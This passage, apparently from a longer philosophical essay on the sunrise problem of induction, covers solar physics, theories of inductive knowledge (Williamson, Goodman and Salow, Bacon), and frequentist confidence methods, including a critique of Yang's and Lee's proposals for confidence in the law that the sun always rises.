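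| An astronomer | extremely close to 1 | extremely close to 1 | extremely close to 0 |

The astronomer knows how the sun works, so she knows roughly how long its regularity can last. Laplace's rule would make her far too doubtful about the next million years, and Haldane's prior would make her almost certain of something she has strong reasons to reject.

Knowing the mechanism also shows where a regularity stops. Karl Popper often pointed out that the old law that the sun rises and sets once every twenty-four hours is false, as travelers found out long ago. In the fourth century BC, Pytheas of Marseille sailed far north and reported a frozen sea and a sun that shone at midnight. The geographer Strabo later dismissed him as a liar. North of the Arctic Circle the sun stays up for days or months in summer, and at the North Pole it rises once a year.

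People around the Mediterranean saw the sun rise every day, which supported the false claim that it rises every day everywhere. They had sampled mornings from only one part of the world, much like Giaquinto's observers of ravens. Someone who knew that the earth is a tilted, spinning sphere could have predicted the midnight sun without travelling. They could also have replaced the false law with a true one, that the sun rises and sets every day at lower latitudes.

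Past observations can mislead about other times as well as other places. In the chapter where he discusses the sunrise, Russell describes a chicken that is fed every day until it is killed, and he remarks that a subtler idea of nature's uniformity would have served the bird better. If the chicken has been fed on 56 days, then on the morning it dies Laplace's rule gives a probability of 57/58 that it will be fed again, higher than on any earlier morning. But each feeding also fattened the chicken and so brought its death closer.

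The sun, similarly, uses up some of its fuel every day. It shines by turning hydrogen into helium in its core, at a rate of about 600 million tons of hydrogen a second. It is about 4.6 billion years old and has enough hydrogen in its core for roughly another five billion. It is also growing brighter, by about 10 percent every billion years, and the oceans will probably evaporate long before the hydrogen runs out. The sun will then swell into a red giant and swallow Mercury and Venus. Astronomers are not sure whether it will also swallow the earth, some seven or eight billion years from now. If the earth survives, the sun may go on rising over it as a white dwarf about the size of the earth, but it will have no new source of energy and will slowly fade.

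Campbell and Franklin would have to agree that nobody should extend the record of past sunrises to all mornings. They argue that we can treat a sample as typical only if we have no reason to think otherwise. Here we do have a reason, because every recorded morning comes from the middle of the sun's life.

The case against G is itself inductive. Astronomers have watched other stars at every stage from birth to collapse, and they have detected neutrinos, particles that fusion in the sun's core gives off, but they infer the sun's future from laws that have held so far. Scientists have also been badly wrong about that future. In 1862 the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought that the sun got its heat from its own contraction, and he estimated that it could not keep warming the earth for many million years more. He made an exception for sources of energy then unknown, and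 fusion turned out to be one. Its discovery lengthened the forecast by a factor of several hundred, but the forecast is still finite.

Logic doesn't rule out some further discovery that would let the sun shine forever, so nobody can be strictly certain that G, "the sun always rises", is false. But the evidence against G is far better than the evidence for it, even though the sun has never been seen to fail. The record of sunrises grows every day, so it will support G most strongly on the last morning that the sun rises.

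## Knowing that the sun will rise

An astronomer who is asked whether the sun will rise tomorrow usually says that she knows it will, rather than quoting odds. If she does know this, induction can give something better than a high probability. Knowledge differs from confidence because nobody can know what is false. If the sun doesn't rise tomorrow, nobody knew tonight that it would, however good their reasons were.

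Fallibilists hold that a person can know something on evidence that does not exclude error. On this view, the astronomer knows that the sun will rise tomorrow even though her evidence leaves a remote chance of a catastrophe tonight. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) defines fallibilism as the view that almost everything we know has a nonzero probability of being false. Infallibilists deny that knowledge can coexist with a chance of error. In their favor, "I know the sun will rise, but it might not" sounds like a contradiction. Fallibilists can answer that "might" usually means a chance of error large enough to make the belief unjustified, and the astronomer's chance of error is far smaller.

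Infallibilists who think that a chance of error always remains must conclude that nobody knows anything about the future. Nelson Goodman seems to have taken this for granted when he remarked that the problem of induction can't be one of "attaining unattainable knowledge" (quoted in Jeremy Goodman and Salow 2021, *Knowledge from Probability*). Timothy Williamson also accepts a strict standard for knowledge, but he thinks that people often meet it.

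### Evidence as knowledge

In Williamson's view, a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If she knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, that fact is part of her evidence, so the sunrise has probability 1 given what she knows. The harder question is how induction could add that fact to her evidence, since applying Bayes's rule to a record of past sunrises always leaves the probability of another below 1.

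Jeffrey Dunn argued in 2014 that it couldn't, and that Williamson's view is therefore inconsistent. In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson answers with one of Dunn's examples, in which someone wakes, sees light through the curtains and concludes that the sun has risen. The example has three stages, with numbers that Dunn supplied.

1. Before she notices the light, the probability that the sun has risen is 0.5. Given light, it would be 0.9.
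2. She notices the light, and Bayes's rule raises the probability to 0.9.
3. A few seconds later she draws the conclusion. If circumstances are favorable, she now knows that the sun has risen, her evidence includes that fact, and its probability is 1.

Dunn found the last step, from 0.9 to 1, mysterious because no new information arrives in between. Williamson replies that new evidence need not come from outside. For example, you may see a vaguely familiar woman at a party and realize minutes after leaving that she was John's sister.

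Knowledge depends on favorable circumstances as well as evidence. People who see white smoke rise from the Sistine Chapel can come to know that there is a new pope. If a Swiss Guard had lit the fire while the cardinals were still voting, the onlookers would have believed the same thing on the same evidence, but they would not have known it.

The same three stages can apply to tomorrow. Suppose two astronomers have the same records and the same physics, and both expect a sunrise, but one lives on an ordinary day and the other on the eve of a collision that nobody has foreseen. The first can know that the sun will rise, and if she does, the probability of a sunrise on her evidence is 1. For the second it is less than 1, though she feels just as sure. So on Williamson's view we can have certainty, in the sense that error is impossible given our evidence, but the astronomers can't find out tonight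 which of them has it.

Unlike a credence of 1 under Bayes's rule, this probability can fall, because people can lose knowledge. If a reliable observatory reports an approaching star, the first astronomer may no longer know that the sun will rise, even if the report is mistaken. Tomorrow's sunrise would then no longer be part of her evidence, and its probability would fall.

### Lottery tickets

Laplace's rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. A ticket in a fair lottery of two million has slightly better odds of losing. Yet many people who say they know that the sun will rise hesitate to say they know that the ticket will lose, so probability alone can't explain why they treat the two cases differently.

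On one explanation, knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. If the ticket were going to win, its owner would still expect it to lose, so he doesn't know that it will lose. But if the sun were not going to rise tomorrow for some undetected reason, we would still expect it to rise, so on this account we don't know that it will. Melchior (2021) notes that Vogel and Sosa have objected that sensitivity accounts leave us no inductive knowledge.

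Safety accounts require instead that the belief could not easily have been false. This seems to separate the sunrise from the lottery, since one different number in the draw would make the ticket win, while stopping the sunrise would take something enormous. But ordinary inductive knowledge includes many things that could easily have gone otherwise. Suppose Jack has tens of thousands of acquaintances, and lightning will strike one of them, Jill, this week. We would ordinarily say that Jack knows it won't strike him, though his position is much like a ticket holder's. Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne use this example for another purpose in *Knowing Against the Odds* (2014). *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues more generally that safety theorists have trouble denying knowledge about lotteries without also denying obvious cases of inductive knowledge.

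In *Epistemology Normalized* (2022), Goodman and Salow hold that we know a possibility doesn't obtain if it is sufficiently less normal than our actual situation. Their 2021 paper measures normality by the probability of each answer to the question under discussion. If the question is whether the sun will rise, we can rule out that it won't, because that answer is vastly less probable than the other. But we can't rule out any ticket when the question is which one will win a lottery, because every answer is equally probable.

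This explains the contrast well, but it makes what someone can know depend on the question they ask. Someone who asks only "Will my ticket win?" can know that it will lose, because one answer is much more probable than the other. Goodman and Salow also point out an odd result of the theory. If Alice holds 999 tickets and a million other people hold 1,000 each, an observer can know that Alice will lose, because she is very slightly less likely to win than anyone else. They suggest requiring that the difference be substantial.

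### A row of a thousand coins

Suppose you know that someone will flip 1,000 fair coins in order and stop at the first heads. In fact, the second coin will land heads. Dorr and colleagues think you can know beforehand that he won't flip the last coin, since that would take 999 tails in a row. You don't know that he won't flip the first, because he will. So there must be a first coin that you know he won't flip. Suppose it is the eighth. Then you know that the seventh won't land tails, because if it did he would go on to flip the eighth. You therefore know that a particular fair coin won't land tails, even though for all you know he will flip it.

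This contradicts a principle they call Fair Coins, which most people would accept. According to it, you can know that a fair coin won't land tails only if you know that nobody will flip it. To keep the principle, you would have to deny knowing that the last coin will stay unflipped. They argue that you would then have to deny knowing other things too. We know that a leaf on a maple tree will be gone by February, even though it may have a high chance of surviving each hour. The same reasoning would imply that we don't know this. And if you can't know now that the leaf will be gone by February, you presumably won't know in February that it is gone unless you go and look.

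In *At the threshold of knowledge*, Rothschild and Spectre reject Fair Coins for a separate reason, that knowledge requires a rational credence above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, you can't know that the seventh coin won't be flipped, because the chance that it will be is 1/64 and your credence that it won't is only about 0.984. The chance that it lands tails is 1/128, so your credence that it won't is about 0.992, which is high enough. *Coin trials* defends a version of the principle for justified belief and argues that we can keep it without becoming skeptics about the future.

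According to Dorr and colleagues, we can know that the sun will rise despite a tiny chance that it won't. This matters because, according to physics, nearly every claim about tomorrow has some chance of being false. But they keep a weaker principle, that if someone will flip a fair coin, then for all you know it will land tails. On their view, what you know today therefore depends partly on what happens later. They also deny that people who know something always know that they know it. Near the limit of what you know about the row of coins, you know that a coin won't land tails without knowing that you know it.

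In *Giving your knowledge half a chance* (2014), Andrew Bacon raises an awkward consequence for Williamson. He considers a thousand fair coins that will be flipped tomorrow and argues that, given what you know today, the probability that a particular coin lands tails is almost 1 if it will land tails and almost 0 if it won't. If he is right, probability given one's knowledge is a poor guide for betting, because nobody can tell beforehand which of the two numbers applies.

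### How far ahead knowledge reaches

If someone can know that the sun will rise tomorrow but not that it will rise every day forever, there must be a limit to how far ahead she can know. Goodman and Salow work out the limit for a fair coin that someone flips until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an observer may believe before the first flip that heads will come within seven flips. If the first lands tails, she may believe only that it will come by the eighth. She has then given up a belief after learning something she had thought quite possible. Salow uses a similar case to question the rule that evidence consistent with all our beliefs should not make us give any of them up.

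Suppose an observer knows that the daily chance of the sun failing to rise is one in a million. On Goodman and Salow's theory, if the question is whether the sun will rise on every one of the next k days, she can know that it will for any k up to about 10,050, or 27 years. But suppose the question is on which day the sun will first fail to rise, which is like asking which ticket will win a lottery. The most probable single answer is tomorrow, since a first failure on any later day also requires a sunrise on every day before it. On the theory, nobody can rule out the most probable answer to a question, so relative to this question she doesn't know that the sun will rise tomorrow.

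An astronomer avoids this problem. Her evidence indicates that the sun will last for billions of years, so tomorrow is among the least probable dates for its end. She can therefore rule out that date under either question, provided that an earlier catastrophe is improbable enough. Understanding how the sun works gives her a better claim to know that it will rise than any number of past sunrises could.

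Learning theorists also use "know" for claims about an endless future. In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, Bob can check Alice's account at every moment, and he can "inductively know" that from some time on it will always hold enough collateral, even though he has no method sure to settle the question eventually. This kind of knowledge can involve mistakes along the way, so it gives Bob no assurance about the next check.

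### May someone who knows ignore the evidence?

If you know that the sun will rise tomorrow, you also know that any evidence against it is misleading, because it supports something false. It seems, then, that you may ignore such evidence. For example, if an observatory announced that a star was about to tear the earth from its orbit, it seems you could ignore the announcement. Saul Kripke discovered this puzzle, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. Baumann's *Knowledge and Dogmatism* discusses a skeptical version associated with Peter Unger, in which nobody may ever ignore contrary evidence in this way, so nobody knows anything. Baumann replies that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore evidence.

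Harman answered that contrary evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you hear the announcement, you no longer know that the sun will rise, so you no longer know that the announcement is misleading. But this doesn't explain why, while you still know that the sun will rise, you shouldn't take a pill that would stop you from ever changing your mind. A fallibilist can say that the announcement is worth hearing because it has a small chance of being right, but on Williamson's view that chance is zero.

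Salow offers a solution that doesn't need fallibilism. He thinks that someone who believes that the sun will rise usually also believes that no reliable source will say otherwise, so she sees nothing to protect herself from. If she does leave that possibility open, she should choose the option that she believes would be better if the two options lead to different outcomes. The pill makes a difference only if strong evidence against the sunrise arrives. On the supposition that it has arrived, she doesn't believe that the sun will rise, so she has no reason to think that the pill would keep her belief true.

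The rule also helps with betting. You may believe outright that Hume died before 1800 and still prefer a hundred dollars to a ticket that pays a hundred dollars if he did. The two differ only if you are mistaken, and then the cash is better. So you can treat the sunrise as settled and still refuse to stake everything you own on it to win a penny.

### From many cases to a law

In *Inductive Knowledge*, Bacon (2018) asks how observing cases could let anyone know a law. Gregor Mendel found that his first generation of hybrid peas always had purple flowers, while the second had purple or white ones in a ratio of about three to one. Before he looked, he couldn't have known that a law fixed the color of the first generation. Bacon's simpler example has a thousand emeralds, each green or blue. A law makes them all green, but for all the observer knows at first, their colors are random. If induction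 can give knowledge, she should be able to know the law after seeing, say, a hundred green emeralds. Two plausible claims conflict with this.

- Before looking, she can't know that random colors won't all happen to come out green, just as she can't know that a given ticket will lose.
- If she can't rule out this fluke before looking, a hundred green emeralds can't rule it out either, because they are just what the fluke would produce.

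If both claims are true, she never knows the law. Someone who rejects the second must say that she learns more from the observations than the colors of the emeralds. But each green emerald makes the fluke more probable, so she would be ruling it out after getting evidence for it. A bookmaker could also exploit her. He sells her a two-dollar ticket that pays a large sum if the first hundred emeralds are green by fluke. If they all turn out green, she thinks she knows that the ticket is worthless and sells it back for one dollar. If they don't, the ticket pays nothing, so he profits either way.

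Bacon prefers to reject the first claim. On this view, she knew before looking that the hundred emeralds wouldn't all be green by fluke, much as we know that a fair coin won't land heads a thousand times in a row. This also has a strange consequence, because if any hundred green emeralds would be enough, she must know the same about every group of a hundred. Together these facts imply that, unless there is a law, more than 900 of the thousand emeralds are blue, which nobody could know in advance.

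Bacon concludes that it matters which emeralds an observer sees. Suppose that aliens once vaporized every crystal in New Mexico that wasn't green. A hundred green emeralds from California can give her knowledge of the law that all emeralds are green, but a hundred from New Mexico can't, because those would have been green even without the law. In Bacon's model, every emerald has a color that it would have had without the law, and the observer can come to know the law only if enough of the emeralds she sees would have been blue. She fails if ten or fewer of the hundred would have been blue. If both colors are equally likely, the chance of this is about 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁶.

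By this test, the record of sunrises poorly supports G, the claim that the sun rises every day forever. The recorded mornings are like the emeralds of New Mexico, because the sun would have risen on them whether or not it was ever going to burn out. So even if G had been true, no one could have known it from the record alone.

### Whether this answers Hume

Hume, who counted the expectation of a sunrise among his "proofs", could accept all this and still ask his question. Williamson explains what follows if we know that the sun will rise. Bacon assumes that we know all emeralds are green, and he excludes properties like "grue" from his example, so his observer never has to rule out emeralds that are green only until tonight. Goodman and Salow propose to set aside "sweeping skeptical impulses" and see what stable account of knowledge emerges. None of them offers a reason, from past sunrises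 alone, to think that we are in the favorable circumstances, and any evidence that we are would have to come from induction.

One can reply that a good starting point doesn't have to be provable to a skeptic. The skeptic allows only premises about the past, and no certain conclusion about tomorrow follows from them. But we can know something without being able to derive it from premises an opponent accepts. Otherwise we would also lose most of our knowledge of the past, including the record of sunrises, since nobody can prove from present impressions alone that his memories are accurate. Dorr and colleagues' leaf example shows how hard it is to confine such doubts to the future.

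This seems right as a defense of saying that we know, but it gives much less to someone who wants assurance tonight. The counter-inductivist, who expects the sun to stay down because it has always risen, can also call his expectation knowledge and add it to his evidence with probability 1. If the sun rises tomorrow, he was wrong, and we may well have known. But tonight he will not accept the record of sunrises as a reason to give up his claim.

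## Complete confidence after finitely many sunrises

Statisticians who want a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone's prior often report a confidence interval, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. In his approach, the confidence level describes the method that produces the interval. A method has 95 percent coverage if, whatever the true value of θ, at least 95 percent of the intervals it produces over many repetitions would contain that value.

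### Confidence intervals and coverage

Suppose the sun has risen on ten mornings out of ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for θ, the probability of a sunrise on any given morning, contains every value that would have given this record a probability of at least 5 percent. If θ were 0.7, the probability of ten sunrises in a row would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the interval excludes 0.7. If θ were 0.8, the probability would have been about 0.107, so the interval includes 0.8. For n sunrises in n mornings, the lower limit is the value at which θⁿ equals 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/n). For n = 10 that is about 0.74, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.

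To illustrate the coverage, suppose many suns all have θ = 0.7 and each is watched for ten days. Fewer than 3 percent of them rise every day. The interval starts at 0.74 and misses the true value only for those suns. For the rest, it starts lower and contains 0.7.

With Lee's record of 2,190,000 sunrises, the interval starts at 1 minus about 1.4 millionths, so it still includes the θ of a sun that fails on average once in 2,500 years. After any unbroken record, the interval includes both 1 and values below it, so it neither rules out G, the claim that the sun rises every day forever, nor singles it out. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, work through the same case with ravens. After ten black ravens, their 95 percent interval for the proportion of black ones starts at 0.69 rather than 0.74 because they divide the 5 percent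 between the two ends. After a thousand it starts at 0.996, which they call very strong support but "still not certainty".

The 95 percent describes the method before anyone has seen a record, so it doesn't mean that θ lies between 0.74 and 1 with a probability of 0.95. Once the record is in, the interval either contains θ or doesn't. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, give a clear example of the difference. Economists had estimated the weight of interest rates, relative to exchange rates, in an index of Norway's monetary conditions, and their 95 percent interval ran from zero to infinity. It contained every possible value, so it could not have been wrong, and Schweder and Hjort call its 95 percent label "an embarrassing conceptual problem". Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, describe a method that has exactly the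 advertised coverage but sometimes produces an empty interval, which cannot contain θ.

Someone who asks about our sun, after our record, wants a number for this case. Two recent proposals offer one.

### Yang's confidence

In *Solving the Problem of Induction*, Yang (2023) proposes that after n successes in n trials, our confidence that the chance of success exceeds x should be 1 − xⁿ⁺¹. If ten swans have all been white, we should be 68.6 percent confident that a swan has more than a 90 percent chance of being white, and after thirty white swans, 96.2 percent confident. A person of about thirty who has seen 10,000 sunrises can be 99.995 percent confident that the sun has more than a 99.9 percent chance of rising each day.

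Yang applies the formula to a turkey in the position of Russell's chicken. A farmer has fed the turkey every morning for two months. Its confidence that the chance of a feeding exceeds 99 percent should be only 1 − 0.99⁶¹, or 45.8 percent, so Yang does not find it surprising that the farmer killed it at Thanksgiving. But this explanation attributes the turkey's mistake to too few mornings. If the farmer had fed it for ten years, the formula would give a confidence indistinguishable from 100 percent, and he could still have killed it the next day. Yang adds that a cow with ten years on the farm would expect a turkey to die at Thanksgiving. That is true, but the cow would know this from seeing what happened to other turkeys, which it could not have learned just from being fed for longer.

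Yang's formula, 1 − xⁿ⁺¹, is exactly Laplace's posterior probability that θ exceeds x, and Yang, like Laplace, assumes that every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. Yang describes Laplace as drawing a new chance at random for every trial, though Laplace's θ was fixed but unknown, like Yang's. The formula also isn't quite a confidence in Neyman's sense. After ten sunrises, Yang's 95 percent range for θ starts at about 0.76. If θ were 0.75, ten sunrises in a row would happen 5.6 percent of the time, so the range would miss θ more than 5 percent of the time.

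The formula doesn't help with G either. As x approaches 1, the confidence that θ exceeds x shrinks, and at x = 1 it is 0. Yang also defines a single "degree of conformation", found by multiplying each x by the confidence that θ exceeds x and taking the largest product. It is 0.47 after two sunrises and 0.999 after 10,000, both lower than Laplace's probabilities for the next sunrise, and it never reaches 1.

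Yang acknowledges that the method needs a chance that stays the same. Yang calls this "identity" and says nobody can prove it, because there is nothing more basic to prove it from. In Yang's example, a demon wants to stop the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses from settling down. It secretly makes the chance of heads 0.6 until the overall proportion reaches 0.55, then 0.4 until the proportion falls to 0.45, and so on forever. Once this is under way, each stage has to be twice as long as all the tosses before it put together. Yang answers that people living within one long stage can discover its chance and use it successfully, and that we have no interest in regularities too brief to use. This explains why we look for stable chances, but it doesn't assure us that the stage won't end tomorrow. Yang allows that every law of physics we know could hold only for one of the demon's stages.

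### Lee's confidence density

In *Resolving the Induction Problem* (first released in January 2020 and most recently revised in February 2025), Youngjo Lee, a statistician at Seoul National University, accepts the constant-chance model and argues that, within it, a finite record can justify complete confidence in G. The method comes from the British statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 tried to obtain a distribution for an unknown quantity from the data without using a prior.

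1. For each value of θ, find the probability of at least as many sunrises as people have observed. Statisticians call this a p-value. For n sunrises in n days it is θⁿ.
2. As θ goes from 0 to 1, so does θⁿ, as a cumulative probability would. So treat θⁿ as the confidence that the true chance is θ or less.
3. The slope of this curve, nθⁿ⁻¹, is the confidence density. The area under it between two values is the confidence that the true chance lies between them.
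4. Divide the density by the probability of the record, θⁿ. What remains is proportional to 1/θ. Lee calls this the implied prior, because a Bayesian who started from it would end up with the same density.

After ten sunrises, the area under the density above 0.74 is 0.95, so this construction gives the ordinary 95 percent interval. Schweder and Hjort recommend reporting the whole density instead of a single interval, because it contains the intervals for every confidence level.

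The implied prior 1/θ is Beta(0,1). The area under it is infinite, so it isn't a genuine probability distribution, but the formulas still work. On Jaynes's interpretation, this prior represents one failure seen before the record begins. After n sunrises, the confidence in another is n/(n+1), and the confidence in m more is n/(n+m). The second value falls to 0 as m grows, so the confidence in G is 0. Lee concedes that this calculation does not defeat the skeptic.

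### Counting failures instead

Lee then applies the same procedure to failures, which have a chance of 1 − θ. The record of ten sunrises in ten days contains no failures. The probability of at least zero failures is 1 whatever the chance of failure, because a count cannot be negative. So the curve in step 2, which previously climbed from 0 to 1, is already at 1 when the chance of failure is 0. This puts all the confidence on θ = 1. The implied prior is now proportional to 1/(1 − θ), or Beta(1,0), which is equivalent to having seen one sunrise and no failures before the record begins.

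| After ten sunrises in ten days | Counting sunrises | Counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Implied prior | Beta(0,1) | Beta(1,0) |
| Confidence that θ is 0.9 or less | 0.349 | 0 |
| Confidence in an eleventh sunrise | 10/11 | 1 |
| Confidence in ten more sunrises | 1/2 | 1 |
| Confidence in G | 0 | 1 |

Apart from the number of days, the right-hand column would be the same after one sunrise or two million. The supplement to the 2020 version derives both results and calls it "a little disturbing" that the confidence depends on which way one counts. Lee then turns to the consequences, but this dependence needs closer examination.

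In both columns, the confidence that θ is 0.9 or less is the probability of an extreme record if θ were exactly 0.9. When we count sunrises, that is the probability of *at least* ten sunrises in ten days, which is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. When we count failures, it is the probability of *more than* ten sunrises in ten days. Ten days cannot contain eleven sunrises, so this probability is 0 for every θ below 1, including 0.9, which gives complete confidence in G.

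With a continuous measurement, such as the lifetime of a light bulb, counting the observed value itself makes no difference, since any exact value has probability 0. Fisher had such measurements in mind. With counts it does matter, especially at the ends of the scale. Lee mentions a compromise, proposed by Schweder and Hjort, that includes half the probability of the exact record. According to Lee, this leads to Jeffreys's Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, under which G would get 0. But for an unbroken record the compromise gives the curve θⁿ/2, which is only 1/2 at θ = 1, so G gets the remaining 1/2 however long the record. Three reasonable-looking conventions therefore give G a confidence of 0, 1/2 and 1 on the same sunrises.

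Counting failures also treats opposite laws differently. After ten heads in ten tosses, Lee's method gives complete confidence that the coin always lands heads, but after ten tails in ten tosses it gives no confidence that the coin always lands tails. Lee notes that using Beta(0,0), an implied prior with no successes or failures, removes the asymmetry, so an unbroken run of either kind gives complete confidence. This choice seems more consistent, but neither the coin nor the record of tosses determines it.

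### Is there a prior after all?

Lee's main objection to the point-mass prior is that nothing in the data justifies the probability of 1/2 it assigns to G. Confidence is supposed to avoid this problem because its implied prior is a by-product of the calculation and nobody has to believe it.

To get answers from Beta(1,0), Lee treats it as the limit of the ordinary priors Beta(1,a) as a shrinks to 0. With a = 0.01, the probability that θ is within a millionth of 1 is already 0.87 before anyone has seen a sunrise, and it approaches 1 as a shrinks further. Lee calculates that the prior probability of n sunrises in n days also approaches 1 for any n. Someone who held the limiting view would therefore have expected the whole record from the start and learned nothing from it. Yet for every a above 0, G has a probability of exactly 0 after any number of sunrises, and this jumps to 1 only at the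 limit.

Lee defends the choice with a coin example. If the manufacturer tells you that two test tosses gave one head and one tail, you know the coin can land tails, so no run of heads should make you sure it always lands heads. Lee interprets Laplace's uniform prior this way. If the manufacturer tells you nothing, Lee considers it natural to be sure that the coin always lands heads, provided you have not seen a tail. Few people would find this natural after one toss, and someone who, unlike them, knew nothing about coins would have even less reason to be sure.

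### Confidence without probability

In the 2020 version, Lee calls the result a "logical probability" and writes that the probability of G after n sunrises is 1. Also in 2020, Lee and Pawitan describe complete confidence as a "100% degree of belief", a few pages after saying that a thousand black ravens do not give certainty. The 2025 version states that confidence is not a probability and doesn't obey Bayes's rule.

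The change is needed because, under Bayes's rule, a probability of 1 can never fall. Lee's confidence can fall because one recalculates it each day from the whole record instead of updating it. As soon as the record includes a failure, the confidence in G is 0.

Lee calls this number an extended likelihood, a quantity for outcomes that are already settled but hidden. When somebody tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, it is already heads or tails, but we still attach to it the 1/2 that described the toss. Similarly, an interval that a 95 percent method has produced either contains the true value or doesn't, and Lee applies the method's 95 percent to that particular interval and calls it confidence. G is also either true or false. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the confidence in G is an estimate of that value.

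This makes the position consistent, but Lee can no longer rely on the reasons for regarding probabilities as degrees of belief. Those reasons, such as the argument that incoherent bets can lead to a sure loss, apply to numbers that obey the laws of probability, which Lee has given up. The meaning of a confidence of 1 must instead come from how well it performs as an estimate.

### Lee's case for it

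Lee's strongest claim is that if G is true, so that the sun rises every day, someone using the method is right about G from the first morning on. Lee calls this the oracle property, since the user does as well as if an oracle had revealed the truth in advance. No probability below 1 achieves it. Lee shows the contrast with the ratio of support for G to support for its denial. Ten sunrises favor G by a ratio of 11 with a point-mass prior, whereas with confidence the ratio is already infinite after one sunrise.

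If G is false, then with probability 1 the sun will sooner or later fail to rise, and the confidence then drops to 0 and stays there. So the estimate ends up right whether G is true or false. Lee adds that this is how science works. Physicists accepted general relativity after the eclipse observations of 1919, and in Lee's view they were entitled to accept it with complete confidence until an observation contradicts it.

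All of this is true of the method, but less of it is special than Lee suggests. The person who answers "always" until the first failure, in the section on convergence, has the same guarantee without any p-values. A confidence of 1 isn't needed to avoid rejecting a true law, either. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/2 for G and accepts it whenever the probability exceeds 1/2 will accept it after one sunrise and never give it up if it is true. Lee counts this as an error for the point-mass prior because the acceptance is only tentative, but after 2,190,000 sunrises the probability is within one part in 2.2 million of 1. The eclipse example also suggests something different, because general relativity won acceptance by predicting an exact and unexpected amount of bending, against a rival that predicted half as much, and a coin landing heads is not comparable to that.

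### How often complete confidence is wrong

If a method makes us completely confident of G from the first observation whenever G is true, it must also sometimes make us completely confident of G when G is false. Suppose we toss a thousand fair coins once each. About five hundred will land heads, and Lee's method will make us completely, and wrongly, confident that each of those coins always lands heads.

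One can fairly reply that one toss is very little evidence and that more tosses would soon expose a fair coin. Chances closer to 1 take longer to expose. If the sun's daily chance of rising is θ, the probability that it rises n days in a row, leaving us completely confident in a false G, is θⁿ.

| True daily chance of a sunrise | Wrongly certain after 10 days | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
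|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each row falls toward 0, as Lee's convergence result requires. But however many days we watch, the probability of error is still about 37 percent if the sun fails on average once in that many days. For Lee's 2,190,000 days, that is one failure in about 6,000 years. If θ is even closer to 1, the probability of error can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent. So a long record alone can't limit the risk of being wrongly certain. We would first have to rule out values of θ just below 1.

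The problem extends to Lee's intervals, because after an unbroken record the interval for θ is the single point 1. If θ is 0.99 and n is 10, this happens 90 percent of the time, so the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value less than 10 percent of the time. Lee reports that coverage near θ = 0.99 can be "quite lower than the stated level" in small samples but recovers as n grows. That is true at 0.99, but for any fixed n, coverage falls to 0 as θ approaches 1, then jumps to 100 percent at θ = 1. The ordinary interval from 0.74 to 1 avoids this drop because it contains both 0.99 and 1.

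Lee defends putting a lump of confidence on a single point by citing the 2023 paper with Hangbin Lee on satellite collisions. Two satellites are an unknown distance θ apart, and radar measures that distance with random error. With a flat prior over their positions, worse measurements lower the calculated probability of a collision because they spread the possible positions over a wider area. Poor data would then make the satellites look safe, a problem known as probability dilution. Lee and Lee show that the confidence distribution avoids this by placing a lump of confidence at exactly θ = 0. The lump is about 0.61 if the measured distance equals the typical size of the error in each direction, and about 0.01 if the measured distance is three times that size.

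This seems a good use of a point mass because the measured distance is continuous, so the confidence distribution has exactly the right coverage for every θ, including zero, and the lump varies smoothly with the evidence. Sunrises are counts, so the lump is always 0 or 1, and coverage near θ = 1 falls far below the stated level. Lee and Lee also dispute a theorem of Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson about false confidence, the tendency of some methods to give strong support to false claims. They argue that the theorem doesn't affect the important claims about the satellites, as long as zero is allowed as a possible distance. Whoever is right about the theorem, a method that gives full confidence to a false G nine times in ten clearly shows false confidence.

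The same paper also points out that an interval alone doesn't always show its confidence level, since methods with 60, 90 and 95 percent coverage can all produce the same interval. After an unbroken record of sunrises, Lee's method produces the point 1 at every confidence level, so labeling the result 100 percent adds no information beyond labeling it 60 percent.

### What Lee concedes

Lee says in the 2025 version that complete confidence doesn't necessarily show G to be true, and mentions in the 2020 version that the actual sun will run out of energy. The result depends on the model of how sunrises come about, which Lee treats like an axiom in mathematics. The reasoning starts once scientists agree that the chance of a sunrise is constant, and Yang admitted to having no proof that it is. Hume asked for a reason to think that the chance will be the same tomorrow.

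Lee also denies that complete confidence should settle how people bet. Lee takes an example from the philosopher Mark Kaplan, a bet that brings you nothing if G is true and costs you a million dollars if G is false. Someone who gives G a probability of 1 has no reason to turn it down, since the expected loss is zero. Lee agrees that accepting would be irrational, because the zero is only an estimate and could be wrong. The risk of error shrinks as the record grows, so a confidence of 1 after a million days is "more convincing" than one after ten.

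It is sensible to trust a confidence of 1 more after a million days than after ten, but the confidence is 1 whenever nobody has seen a failure and 0 whenever somebody has, however long the record is. To work out how much more trust the longer record deserves, we need another measure, which must account for how likely it is that the sun almost always rises but sometimes fails to.

It is also hard to reconcile with another of Lee's suggestions, that confidence in a hypothesis could be the price a market of scientists agrees on for it. At a price of 1, a buyer spends a dollar on a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss lands heads, so he can lose the dollar but never gain anything.

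### Accepting a claim and believing it

In a paper from November 2025, nine months after Lee's last revision, Costa regards Lee's confidence as a rule for acting, not a measure of belief, and writes that Lee's approach "replaces epistemology with policy". The rule may succeed very often in the long run, but Costa argues that this does not explain why a person should believe the conclusion in a single case, which is what Hume wanted to know.

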